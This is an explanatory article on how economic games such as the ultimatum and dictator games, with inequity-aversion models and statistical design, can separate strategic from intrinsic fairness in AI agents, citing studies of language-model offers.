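# Telling strategic from intrinsic fairness in AI agents with economic games

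## Strategic and intrinsic fairness, and the games that separate them

Economic games are short experiments in which players make choices under fixed rules, and each player's earnings depend on those choices. Economists and psychologists use them to study bargaining, trust and fairness. Several of the best-known games involve little more than one player dividing a sum of money with another. Researchers designed the games for people, but in the last few years they have also run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models now work as AI agents, which buy, negotiate or allocate things on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal).

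Researchers can use these games to find out why an agent behaves fairly. It may split money evenly because it would lose something by splitting it unevenly, or because it gives some weight to what the other side gets. The difference matters most to people who cannot retaliate, since an agent that is fair only to avoid a loss has no reason to be fair to them.

### One offer, four explanations

Suppose an agent proposes how to split $100 with a stranger. The stranger can accept or reject the split, and if they reject it, neither gets anything. The agent offers $45. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the money in take-it-or-leave-it games like this one.

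An agent could offer $45 purely to maximise its own payoff. If it expects strangers to refuse small offers, it may calculate that offering $45 earns it more on average than offering $20. Such an agent would cut its offer once the other player could no longer refuse.

Alternatively, the agent may value the stranger's share for its own sake. It would then prefer keeping $55 and giving the stranger $45 to keeping $80 and giving $20, even when it knows the stranger would accept $20.

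Norm-following would produce the same $45. An agent follows a norm when it chooses what people usually approve of in a situation like this one, whatever the consequences for the other party. Language models can do this by imitating the human writing they learned from. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They suspect that several gave more than human players did because text on the internet often emphasises fairness, and the models may default to the socially desirable answer without evaluating the payoffs. The extreme case is game recognition, where a model identifies the task as a famous published experiment and repeats the textbook result.

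The remaining explanation is obedience. The principal may have told the agent to be fair, or the developer may have trained it to act as a considerate assistant. When Polachek and colleagues added a single sentence telling the models to imitate human behaviour, most of the models raised their offers. The line between obedience and intrinsic fairness is blurry, because any weight a model gives to other people's shares also came from its training. A tester can still check whether the fairness disappears when the instruction is removed or when the principal asks for the opposite.

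### When fairness stops paying

Fairness is strategic when it is the agent's best way to raise its own payoff, given how others will respond. It is intrinsic when the agent gives weight to the other party's share itself, and so stays fair even when fairness cannot raise its own payoff. The obvious test is to remove the gain from being fair and see whether the agent still acts fairly.

Affonso's data contain a clear example, though it involves cooperation rather than splitting money. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same pair plays ten rounds, cooperating early can raise a player's earnings by keeping the partner cooperative, but this incentive is gone in round ten. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten.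 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 began at 99 to 100% and still cooperated in 56 to 57% of final rounds, compared with the 10 to 20% typical of people. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern looks strategic. Affonso reads the Claude pattern as cooperation valued for its own sake, but concedes that the design cannot rule out that these models are just not inclined to reason backwards from the last round.

A tester can directly observe whether an agent stays fair when fairness no longer pays, but needs separate evidence that the agent does so because it gives weight to the other party's share. Habits, norms and standing instructions can also keep an agent fair after the payoff is gone. Fairness that survives the removal of every reward therefore passes one necessary test for being intrinsic, but the test rules out only payoff maximisation, not these other explanations.

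"Intrinsic" also describes behaviour. It means that the other party's share affects the agent's choices, whether or not the agent experiences concern, guilt or anything at all. Economists take the same approach to people. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) assigns numerical weights to how much a person dislikes unequal outcomes and deliberately leaves open why the weights are positive. Someone who dislikes inequality itself and someone who resents the bad intentions behind it can have the same weights.

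### The rules of the four games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a fixed sum, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, reported the first experiment on it. Werner Güth had seen earlier studies in which people shared rewards fairly although nobody could object, and he wondered whether fairness would survive the simplest strategic interaction. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that the organisers of a 1977 workshop gave him 1,000 German marks towards finding out. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the 21 proposers offered 37% on average, and the most common offer was half; a week later, with experienced players, the average fell to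 32% and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40%, with 16% of offers rejected.

In the ultimatum game, a responder who turns down $10 out of $100 gives up $10, which rules out pure payoff maximisation as the motive. The proposer's offer doesn't rule it out, since greed combined with fear of rejection can produce an even split as readily as generosity can.

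The dictator game removes the fear of rejection. One player divides the money and the other has no say, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. Forsythe and colleagues (1994) were the first to compare offers in the two games, according to Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*. People give less in the dictator game than they offer in the ultimatum game, though many still give something. Average giving is 10 to 25% in the survey and about 28% in a larger 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, whose figure is now the one usually cited. Both this and the 40% for ultimatum offers are averages over experiments whose results vary with the wording, and how firmly they replicate is a separate question. The dictator average also obscures a split in the population, since the most common gifts are nothing and exactly half.

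Strategic fairness cannot explain giving in a dictator game if nobody can reward or punish the giver later. Norm-following still could, since a dictator may hand over half because it is customary.

The third-party punishment game adds an observer. In the version that Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, player A has 100 tokens and may transfer any number of them to player B, who has none and makes no decision. Player C has 50 tokens and sees what A did. For each token that C spends, A loses three. C gains nothing by spending, so payoff maximisation cannot explain it, just as it cannot explain rejections in the ultimatum game. The design also rules out hurt pride, which may be why a responder rejects a mean offer, because A did nothing to C and C can only be reacting to how A treated B.

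The hidden-payoff game tests whether generosity in the dictator game reflects concern for the other player's outcome. It comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. The dictator does not know how each option affects the other player but can find out for free by clicking a button. A dictator who cares about the other player's share has good reason to click, while one who shares only to avoid the awkwardness of being knowingly selfish has a reason not to. Many participants chose not to find out, and fair behaviour decreased. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding in a double-blind design with controls for other explanations. Giving in the plain dictator game is therefore not enough to show that a player cares about the result.

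None of these games was designed to rule out obedience as an explanation for fair behavior, at least the kind of obedience that applies to AI agents. Human participants may try to please an experimenter, but they haven't been trained by a developer or given written instructions by a principal. Anyone testing an AI agent has to add a way to rule out this explanation.

### Best responses and the subgame-perfect prediction

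A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players will do. Strategic fairness is defined in terms of the best response, which is easy to confuse with the standard game-theoretic prediction for the ultimatum game. That prediction is much less generous to the responder.

The prediction comes from reasoning backwards. Assume that both players care only about money and know this about each other. A responder facing $1 out of $100 compares $1 with nothing and accepts. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest coin available. (An offer of zero also works, since the responder is then indifferent between accepting and rejecting.)

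The backward reasoning is needed because best responses alone don't determine how the money is divided. Take a responder who will reject anything under $50 and a proposer who offers exactly $50. Each is responding optimally to the other, since the proposer would get nothing by offering less and the responder would get nothing by rejecting the $50. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium, and Güth and Kocher point out that one exists for every possible division of the money. But the responder's threat isn't credible, because a responder who cares only about money would accept $10 if the proposer offered it. Subgame perfection, a refinement by the economist Reinhard Selten, requires each player's plan to be optimal at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches under the plan. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out, leaving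 only the tiny offer.

Human responders often reject low offers, which changes what a selfish proposer should do. Fehr and Schmidt's survey reports that responders reject offers below 20% with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. A proposer who offers $15 out of $100 and faces even odds of rejection earns $42.50 on average. One who offers $45, which responders almost always accept, earns close to $55. Based on observed rejection rates, Güth and Kocher put the most profitable offer at either around 40% or an even split. An agent that offers $45 may therefore be maximising its own money very well, and departing from the subgame-perfect prediction only because it expects responders unlike the one the prediction assumes.

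All of this applies to one-shot games, in which the players meet once and nothing carries over to later encounters. Repeated play makes strategic and intrinsic fairness harder to tell apart, because a generous offer can win later cooperation, and rejecting an offer at a loss can build a reputation for toughness. Some theorists, including the economist Ken Binmore, have argued that one-shot laboratory games have the same problem, because people learn habits suited to the repeated dealings of everyday life and bring them to games where they make no sense.

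Fehr and Fischbacher tested in 2003 whether responders were acting on habit, using a series of ten ultimatum games, each against a different opponent. Proposers could see the responder's full record in one condition but not in the other. If responders were acting on habit, this should have made no difference. Slightly more than 80% of the 72 responders demanded more when proposers could see their record, and they adjusted almost at once when the condition changed. Most people, then, can tell one-shot play from repeated play. They still reject low offers when no reputation is at stake, which gives some support to fairness (or punishing unfairness) as the better explanation of the human results. Because the experiment tested people, it doesn't show whether the same is true of a language model.

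### Writing the preference down

Inequity aversion is a preference in which a player loses utility, the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome, from having less than another and, to a lesser degree, from having more. For two players, Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model gives player 1 the utility

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

where x₁ is player 1's own money and x₂ is the other player's. The term with α (alpha) is the penalty for having less: the size of the shortfall, multiplied by how much player 1 minds being behind. The term with β (beta) is the penalty for having more. Since nobody is both behind and ahead, at most one penalty applies at a time, and with equal payoffs both are zero. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0.

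Fehr and Schmidt assume that β, a player's dislike of being ahead, is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, their dislike of being behind. They thought β = 1 was implausible because a player would then throw away a dollar just to shrink their own lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 would give up $1 if that took $1.25 from someone richer, and Fehr and Schmidt concluded from the bargaining evidence that such people exist.

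In the dictator game, only β matters. Keeping all $100 is worth 100 − 100β, and an even split is worth 50. A dictator with β = 0.6 therefore shares equally (50 beats 40), while one with β = 0.3 keeps everything (70 beats 50). The switch comes at β = 0.5. A tester using the standard game would therefore miss that the player with β = 0.3 gives weight to the other's share. If the experimenter tripled every dollar handed over, the same player would give $25, leaving both with $75.

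The model also predicts that dictators give either nothing or half. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt address this by letting the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the lead, so that a dictator gives some money but less than half.

In the ultimatum game, the offer depends mostly on the responder's α. A responder accepts a share s below one half only if s is larger than α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 20% when α = 1/3 and 30% when α = 0.75, and it approaches but never reaches one half as α grows. A proposer who knows the threshold and has β below 0.5 offers exactly that much. So a proposer with β = 0.3 and one with β = 0 both offer $40 to a responder with α = 2. The average human offer of 40% is therefore compatible with a proposer who gives no weight to the other player's share.

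Norm-following has a formula too. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, use a version in which a player who falls short of a norm c* by choosing c gets

u = x − γ(c − c*)²

and simply gets x, the player's own money, after meeting or exceeding the norm. Here γ (gamma) is the strength of the player's desire to conform, and squaring the shortfall makes large breaches much more costly than small ones. The other player's payoff appears nowhere. Yet in a dictator game where the norm is an even split and the total is 1, a player with γ = 2.5 gives 30%, close to the human average. Dictator giving alone cannot tell this player from someone with a curved version of inequity aversion.

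The two formulas predict different behavior when giving no longer affects how much the recipient ends up with. Suppose the experimenter will top up the recipient to $50 whatever the dictator gives. A dictator with β = 0.6 now keeps the whole $100, because any gift of up to $50 leaves the recipient with the same $50. A norm-follower who still thinks it proper to give half continues to give money.

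### From people to language models

Researchers first used language models in these games mostly as stand-ins for human participants. Polachek and colleagues cite 2023 work by Aher and colleagues, Argyle and colleagues, and the economist John Horton, and say the motive was scale and low cost, since a researcher can query a model thousands of times for less than a laboratory session costs. The goal in such work is to imitate human answers, so the main question is how closely a model's offers match people's.

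Researchers now have a different reason to study how models play economic games. Affonso's reason is that models negotiate contracts and buy supplies for people, whose results depend on how the models play. Researchers then need to rule out imitation, because an agent that reproduces the human average in a familiar experiment may act differently when the money is real and the task looks new.

It is also unclear which norm a norm-following agent should follow. Niszczota and Antoniou asked a representative British sample to judge every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game, made either by a person or by a language model acting as that person's delegate. Raters judged the model's divisions less appropriate than a person's, although the most common ratings were the same for both.

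## Deciding what is at stake for the agent

All four games assume that the player wants the money. Experimental economists make sure of this by paying participants in cash according to their choices, so a student who gives away $5 goes home with $5 less. They call this inducing value, and the economist Vernon Smith set out the conditions for it in the 1970s and 1980s. Participants must prefer more of the reward to less, their choices must determine how much they get, and the reward must outweigh the other things they care about during the session.

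A language model told "you have $100" in an economic game receives no real money, whatever it chooses. It has no account to hold any, and its developer may never have trained it to accumulate imaginary dollars. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found no settled practice for describing payment. Four described a hypothetical payment scheme to the model, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks.

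Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how a missing stake distorts the results. Multiply the player's own money by a weight λ (lambda), which is 1 in the original model:

U₁ = λx₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

A dictator with $100 now splits it evenly whenever β is above λ/2. With the same dislike of being ahead, β = 0.3, the dictator keeps everything if λ = 1 and gives away half if λ = 0.2. If λ = 0, any dislike of being ahead leads to an even split. A model's generous gift may therefore reflect indifference to money more than concern for the other player. A tester has to find a stake that gives λ a meaningful value.

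### Points in a prompt

The simplest method is to describe the stake in words. In the dictator game of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an even simpler prompt, which tells the model it is a decision maker paired with another player and asks how many of 100 dollars it gives away, without making keeping the money a goal.

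A tester can give an agent a stake in the game by telling it to earn as many points as possible. A "costly" gift is then one that lowers the score the agent was told to maximize. Because every gift goes against the instructions, an agent that follows instructions poorly can look generous.

The evidence on whether models respond to stated rewards is mixed. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Average accuracy was 68.1% when they told the models there was no pay and 68.6% when they promised $0.50 per correct answer. They conclude that a model has no effort to hold back, because it runs the same computation whatever the pay. That seems too strong for models that can vary how long they reason, and four of the eight tasks were so easy (90 to 100%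 correct) that pay could hardly raise accuracy. The experiment also measured how well models perform, whereas the fairness games measure what they choose.

Stated rewards seem to affect choices. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) used a game whose stated goal was to maximise points. According to *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), the model picked 1, 2 or 3, and 3 scored best, but in some versions picking 3 also brought a brief "pain" of a stated intensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each gave up points in most of their answers once the stated pain or pleasure passed some threshold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain at any intensity. Several models therefore weighed points against something else, though the points, pain and pleasure existed only as text.

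A tester also cannot assume that a model adopts the goal in its instructions. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten agents to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent needed pieces of information that others held, and sending a piece cost the sender nothing. When software made all the requests and the agents mainly had to answer them, groups running OpenAI's o3 completed 15% of the achievable tasks, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software answered the requests instead, o3 reached 95%, so it could play the game but was failing to share. A small payment for sharing improved the performance of models that had cooperated poorly, which again suggests that stated payoffs can influence a choice.

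A tester can check whether the model prefers a larger payoff for itself by offering it a choice between $60 and $40, with nobody else affected. If it doesn't reliably take the $60, the tester can't interpret its gifts in a dictator game. If it does, λ is above zero but could still be very small, so the tester also needs to test what the model will give up for extra money.

### A budget the agent needs

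Giving can be a real sacrifice if the agent shares something it needs for its own task, such as turns, computing time or tool calls, because it then has less left to finish its work. The stake no longer depends on imaginary money, only on the agent trying to complete the task, which developers train for.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varied the number of turns in which an agent could finish its own task and do optional favours for another agent. The favour rate was 86% with 15 turns, 43% with eight and zero with four. Agents with four turns still completed 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers told these agents to help where possible, the favour rate rose to 87%, so four turns were enough to help. Without that instruction, the agents put their own task first. To measure what an agent gives up by doing a favour, a tester would also need to know how much helping lowers its success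 rate on its own task.

A budget has to constrain the agent in practice, and one that is only stated in the prompt may not. *SyncMind* (2025), which tested an earlier generation of coding agents, raised their stated budget from $1,000 to $3,000 and found that they asked for paid help about as often as before. Halving or doubling the price of help made almost no difference either.

Even with a binding limit, agents can manage their budget badly. In *R^3-Bench* (2026), several problems share one allowance of computation. Under strong pressure, models missed problems they could have solved, mostly because they had used up the allowance on others. An agent that refuses to share might therefore have used too much of its budget elsewhere, and one that shares might not have noticed that this leaves it with less. Running the same task with no one for the agent to help would show how well it manages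 its budget in general.

*The Energy Society* (2026) goes further by having agents spend energy on reasoning, earn it by solving jobs, and become inactive when it runs out. They can also donate energy to others, including agents that have run out. Donating limits what the donor can do next. But the prompt tells the agents to care about staying active, so here too, part of their motive comes from an instruction.

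### The reward of a trained agent

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent repeatedly so that actions followed by a high reward become more common. If researchers train an agent from scratch and use the game's payoff as the reward, they know the payoff because they wrote it. A "costly" action is then one that lowers the same payoff that training increased. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) points to earlier work of this kind, in which trained agents harvest a shared resource and researchers study the policies the agents learn.

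Such agents would make good controls for fairness tests. A researcher could reward one agent only for the money it earns and another for the money it earns minus a penalty for being ahead, then check whether the tests tell them apart. If the tests can't separate two agents with known preferences, their results are weak evidence about an agent whose preferences are unknown.

Knowing an agent's reward isn't enough to predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations. An agent trained only on ultimatum games might offer 40% in its first dictator game out of habit, because it has never played with a recipient who cannot refuse. Language models also go through reinforcement learning, but their rewards typically depend on things like human ratings and completed tasks, so we can't infer from those rewards how much a model values a dollar in a dictator game.

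### A principal's money

When an agent acts on behalf of someone else (the principal), the obvious stake is the principal's money. "Costly" means the principal ends up with less. A fair offer is then strategic if it is the best way to raise the principal's payoff, and intrinsic if the agent gives weight to the other side even at the principal's expense. A tester can make the stake real by paying human participants whatever their agents earn for them, although the agent has to take the tester's word for it.

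In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) compared a model playing the ultimatum game for itself with the same model advising a human. They tested six models with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to divide, telling the model in some trials that its opponent was a person and in others that it was another AI. Each model therefore faced 16 combinations in the proposer's role. They first drew 100 answers per combination, then reduced this to 50, and began a fresh conversation for each answer.

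They then estimated how much each factor changed the offer. In the table, the middle column shows the estimated offer at a stake of $10 when the model plays for itself against another AI. The right-hand column shows the change when the model advises a human, averaged over all stakes and both kinds of opponent.

| Model | Offer when playing for itself | Change when advising a human |
|---|---|---|
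| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.6% | −71.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.6% | −12.8 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.9% | −10.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.3% | −5.3 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.0% | −1.1 points |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | +0.9 points |

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B offers almost everything when playing for itself and about 20% as an adviser. The drop is even larger when the opponent is an AI. In a more detailed regression by Araujo and Uhlig, its estimated offers at a $10 stake are 92% for itself and 7% as an adviser. The changes for Gemma and Mistral are too small to distinguish from zero, but Gemma's average combines two large effects in opposite directions. Against an AI, its estimated offer falls from 50% for itself to about zero as an adviser at $10, but rises from 5% to 86% at $10,000.

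Inequity aversion cannot easily explain an offer of 92%. A player who dislikes inequality would offer more than an even split only if it expected the responder to refuse an even split. Llama may place no value on having money, in which case it loses nothing it values by giving it away. It may also be trying to make sure the responder accepts, a concern that often appears in the models' written explanations.

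The wording might also explain some of the change. Only the advising prompts open with "I need your help with an economic problem", which could lead a model to treat the question as a textbook exercise and give the textbook answer, a tiny offer. A cleaner comparison would change only who receives the money.

Whichever explanation is right, a claim about a model's fairness is incomplete unless it specifies whose money is at stake, who the opponent is and how large the sum is. Llama-3.3-70B would seem extremely generous to a tester who saw it in only one role and stingy to a tester who saw it only in the other. The adviser's role is closer to how people use commercial agents, but Araujo and Uhlig's human proposers ask how much they should offer, whereas an agent with authority to bargain makes the offer itself.

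### What people expect of a delegated player

If a model's conduct depends on whom it plays for, human norms might also depend on this. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this by asking participants to rate how appropriate each possible choice was, from very inappropriate (−1) to very appropriate (+1). Participants earned a bonus if one randomly selected rating matched the most common answer in their group, so the ratings measure what people believe others approve of.

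In their British dictator-game experiment, the 1,153 participants rated an even split of the £10 highest whether a person or the model made it, but they rated the model lower than the person for every gift from £0 to £7. The difference was largest for gifts of £4 and £5, at about 0.2 on the two-point scale. Since an even split is hardly selfish, participants probably also disapproved of delegating the decision to a model.

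In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They judged it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on a person's behalf than for a person to reject one directly. They also judged it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from another person, but only when the offer gave the responder more than half. Their judgments did not reliably differ for low offers, so the result doesn't suggest that people want to punish models more harshly than humans for making them.

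An agent that follows human norms should therefore aim for an even split when it plays for a principal, as a person would. Llama-3.3-70B's drop to about 20% does not fit that norm, if the norm for dictators also applies to proposers in the ultimatum game. Niszczota and Antoniou did not ask about a model that plays for itself, so we cannot compare the 92% with their ratings.

### Comprehension, context and sampling

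A model that misreads the rules can look generous or mean by accident. Wang and colleagues found that almost none of the 12 studies they reviewed gave models examples or comprehension questions. Araujo and Uhlig do not describe a comprehension check, and some of their models' explanations include the false claim that the ultimatum game is zero-sum. A tester could ask what each player gets if the responder refuses $20 out of $100, and who receives the proposer's share. Asking in a separate conversation keeps the questions from influencing the choice, but shows only that the model usually understands the rules.

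Researchers also need to count refusals and malformed answers. Some models reply that an AI cannot take part in a study. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the 12 studies reported how often they got invalid answers. If a model gives more invalid answers in one condition than in another, discarding them can create a false difference between the conditions or hide a real one.

A one-shot game requires a fresh conversation for each decision. Otherwise the model's earlier choices remain in its context, and it may repeat them for consistency or treat the series as a repeated game. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) recommends using a model's API instead of its chat website, because the website may carry over memory or custom instructions and seldom lets the user keep the model version fixed.

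The system prompt, the text that a developer or operator places ahead of the conversation, can change the result outright. To produce contrasting behaviour on purpose, *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* inserts a single word, "generous" or "selfish", before "decision maker". Wang and colleagues found that giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, changed its preferences but not how consistently it pursued them. Anyone testing a deployed agent should therefore use the system prompt it runs with and publish the full text. (How far offers move under rewordings that should make no difference is a separate problem.)

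Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives them space to work out what the responder will accept, so turning it on may make an agent more strategic without changing how much it cares about the other side. Araujo and Uhlig allowed DeepSeek's model 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and the others 200, and their answer template put the explanation before the amounts, so every model wrote some justification first. The bare $100 prompt permits only a number, so a tester who compares offers from the two set-ups is partly comparing the amount of reasoning. Running each game with and without written reasoning would separate the effects, though Lin warns against treating that reasoning as a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

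Lastly, testers choose a temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so repeated answers are almost identical. At one, it samples from its learned probabilities, so repeated answers show how often it would make each offer. Of the 12 studies, five used a temperature of one and three used zero. Using default temperatures doesn't make models comparable, since the defaults of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested ranged from 0.3 to 1. Even at zero, hardware rounding and unannounced model updates can change the answers.

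### Why 150 answers are not 150 subjects

If a tester asks one model the same question 150 times, each time in a fresh conversation, all the answers come from a single set of trained parameters. In a human experiment, 150 answers would usually come from 150 people with different upbringings and views about money. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the model's answers may be independent draws from its range of possible answers, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. They show precisely how this model responds to this prompt, but very little about other models or prompts.

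Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from many. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for the damage, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per model, and ρ (rho) measures how similar answers from the same model are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than answers from different models, to 1, when they are identical. The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. With ten models, 150 answers per model and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 75.5, so the 1,500 answers give about as much information about models in general as 20 independent ones. Doubling the answers per model leaves the effective sample size at about 20.

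The unit of analysis depends on the claim. For a claim about how one model answers one prompt, the unit is the fresh conversation, and 150 are plenty. For a claim about one model's fairness, it is the independently written scenario, because the claim should hold for more than one wording. For a claim about language models in general, it is the model, and few studies test enough of them. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 8 to 12%. Two models from the same company may not be independent, since they can share training data and methods.

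Araujo and Uhlig compute their standard errors as if every answer were independent. For Llama-3.3-70B, they report a drop of 71.6 points with a standard error of 1.3, based on 1,500 answers. That is a fair measure of precision for the prompts they used, but those prompts combined four wordings, two for each role, with four sums of money. The evidence that Llama becomes less generous whenever it works for a principal is therefore much weaker than the standard error suggests.

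Adding wordings helps far more than repeating the same one. Suppose a model's average offer varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, and its answers to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error for the model's typical offer is about 15 points with 150 answers to one wording, but only about 3 with five answers to each of 30 wordings. The tester can then compare conditions within each wording. For example, each scenario can be written in two versions, one where the agent keeps the money and one where its principal does, and the tester can compare the average answers to the two. This gives 30 paired differences, so the sample size to report is 30.

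## Comparing dictator and ultimatum offers

A tester can find out whether fear of rejection explains an agent's fair offer by taking away the other player's power to reject it. The agent divides a sum in an ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, and in a separate conversation divides the same sum in a dictator game, where they can't. The offer gap is the average share offered in the ultimatum game minus the average share given in the dictator game. An agent that offers an average of 45% in the ultimatum game and gives an average of 10% in the dictator game has a gap of 35 percentage points.

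Economists often split the average ultimatum offer into two parts, using the average dictator gift to measure fairness and the difference between the two averages to measure strategy. Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003), in *Bargaining by Children*, compared the two games in children aged seven to 18. Younger children made and accepted smaller ultimatum offers, and most of the change with age seemed to come from a growing preference for fairness, not from better bargaining. Splitting offers this way can be very inaccurate, even for a player who calculates perfectly.

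### Removing the veto and nothing else

The two prompts should differ only where the rules differ. The ultimatum version might read "The other player can accept or refuse your offer. If they refuse, neither of you gets anything." The dictator version would replace this with "The other player receives the amount you offer." The sum, the description of the other player, the role names and the request for an answer should be identical. The tester should choose the role names carefully, because "dictator" sounds like an accusation and "responder" implies that the other player can respond. Neither prompt should include advice on how to play.

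Even in this pair, only the ultimatum prompt mentions refusal, and the mention alone could make a model think about fairness. Economists use a variant called the impunity game, in which the other player can refuse but loses only their own share, so the proposer risks nothing. If an agent offers 45% in the ultimatum game and 10% in the impunity game, it is responding to the risk of losing money. If it offers 45% in both, the word "refuse" may be enough to raise its offer.

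For a single pair of prompts, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(s_U²/n_U + s_D²/n_D)

where s_U and s_D are the standard deviations of the ultimatum and dictator answers, and n_U and n_D are the numbers of answers. With 150 answers to each prompt and standard deviations of 10 points, the standard error is about 1.2 points. That covers only these two prompts. With many differently worded pairs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the pairs' gaps divided by the square root of the number of pairs. If gaps vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, 30 pairs give a standard error of 2.7.

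### The comparison in people

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games with and without real payment. If a taste for fairness fully explained ultimatum offers, removing the responder's veto, as the dictator game does, would not change them. But when the researchers paid the players, the results of the two games differed significantly, whether the sum was $5 or $10. They concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. Fairness may still have contributed, since more than half of the dictators gave something.

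They also repeated their experiments. The results of both games replicated when players were paid, but the ultimatum results did not replicate without payment. As far as anyone knows, a language model always plays without payment, so the closest human precedent for its ultimatum offers is the unpaid condition, whose results did not replicate.

Human dictators give 28% on average and human proposers in ultimatum games offer 40%, which suggests a gap of roughly 12 points. But the two averages come from different collections of experiments, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison within one study.

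### Gaps for players with known preferences

Suppose responders accept offers of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 1, and the proposer knows this. A selfish proposer maximizes its expected share, which is the share it keeps multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The five offers give expected shares of 0.18, 0.40, 0.525, 0.57 and 0.50 of the pie, so it offers 40%. As a dictator it gives nothing, so the gap between its ultimatum and dictator offers is 40 percentage points.

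Now take a proposer with β = 0.3 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, who loses 0.3 units of utility for each unit it is ahead. If the responder accepts a share s, the proposer's utility is

(1 − s) − 0.3(1 − 2s)

and after a rejection it is zero, because both players have nothing. Multiplying by the acceptance probabilities gives 0.132, 0.31, 0.435, 0.513 and 0.50, so this proposer also offers 40%. As a dictator it keeps everything. Its two decisions are identical to the selfish player's, although the other player's share carries weight for it.

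The same calculation for other players gives the following results. The last row uses Niszczota and Antoniou's norm-following formula, with an even split as the norm.

| Player | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| Mild dislike of being ahead (β = 0.3) | 0% | 40% | 40 points |
| Stronger dislike (β = 0.4) | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Very strong dislike (β = 0.6) | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
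| Norm-follower (γ = 2.5) | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

The player with β = 0.4 has the largest gap between its two offers. Its dislike of being ahead is too weak to make it share as a dictator, but in the ultimatum game, where the choice between offering 40% and 50% is close, it is enough to make the player offer 50%. A tester who treated the gap as a measure of selfishness would rank this player as more selfish than one that cares only about money. The norm-follower's offers come closest to the human averages, even though it gives no weight to what the other player receives.

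A positive gap does show that the agent changes its offer when the other player can refuse. It can't show that the agent would be indifferent to the other player if refusal were impossible, because a dictator gift of zero is compatible with any β below 0.5. Testers can narrow this down by changing what a gift is worth. If the experimenter multiplies each dollar given by m, a dictator shares when β is above 1/(1 + m). *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* includes dictator games with multipliers of 0.25 and 4, though for another purpose. Those two versions have thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, so running them alongside the ordinary game would place β in one of four ranges. (The range of allowed choices matters too, since people give less when they also have the option of taking money.)

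### Ten models, five stakes

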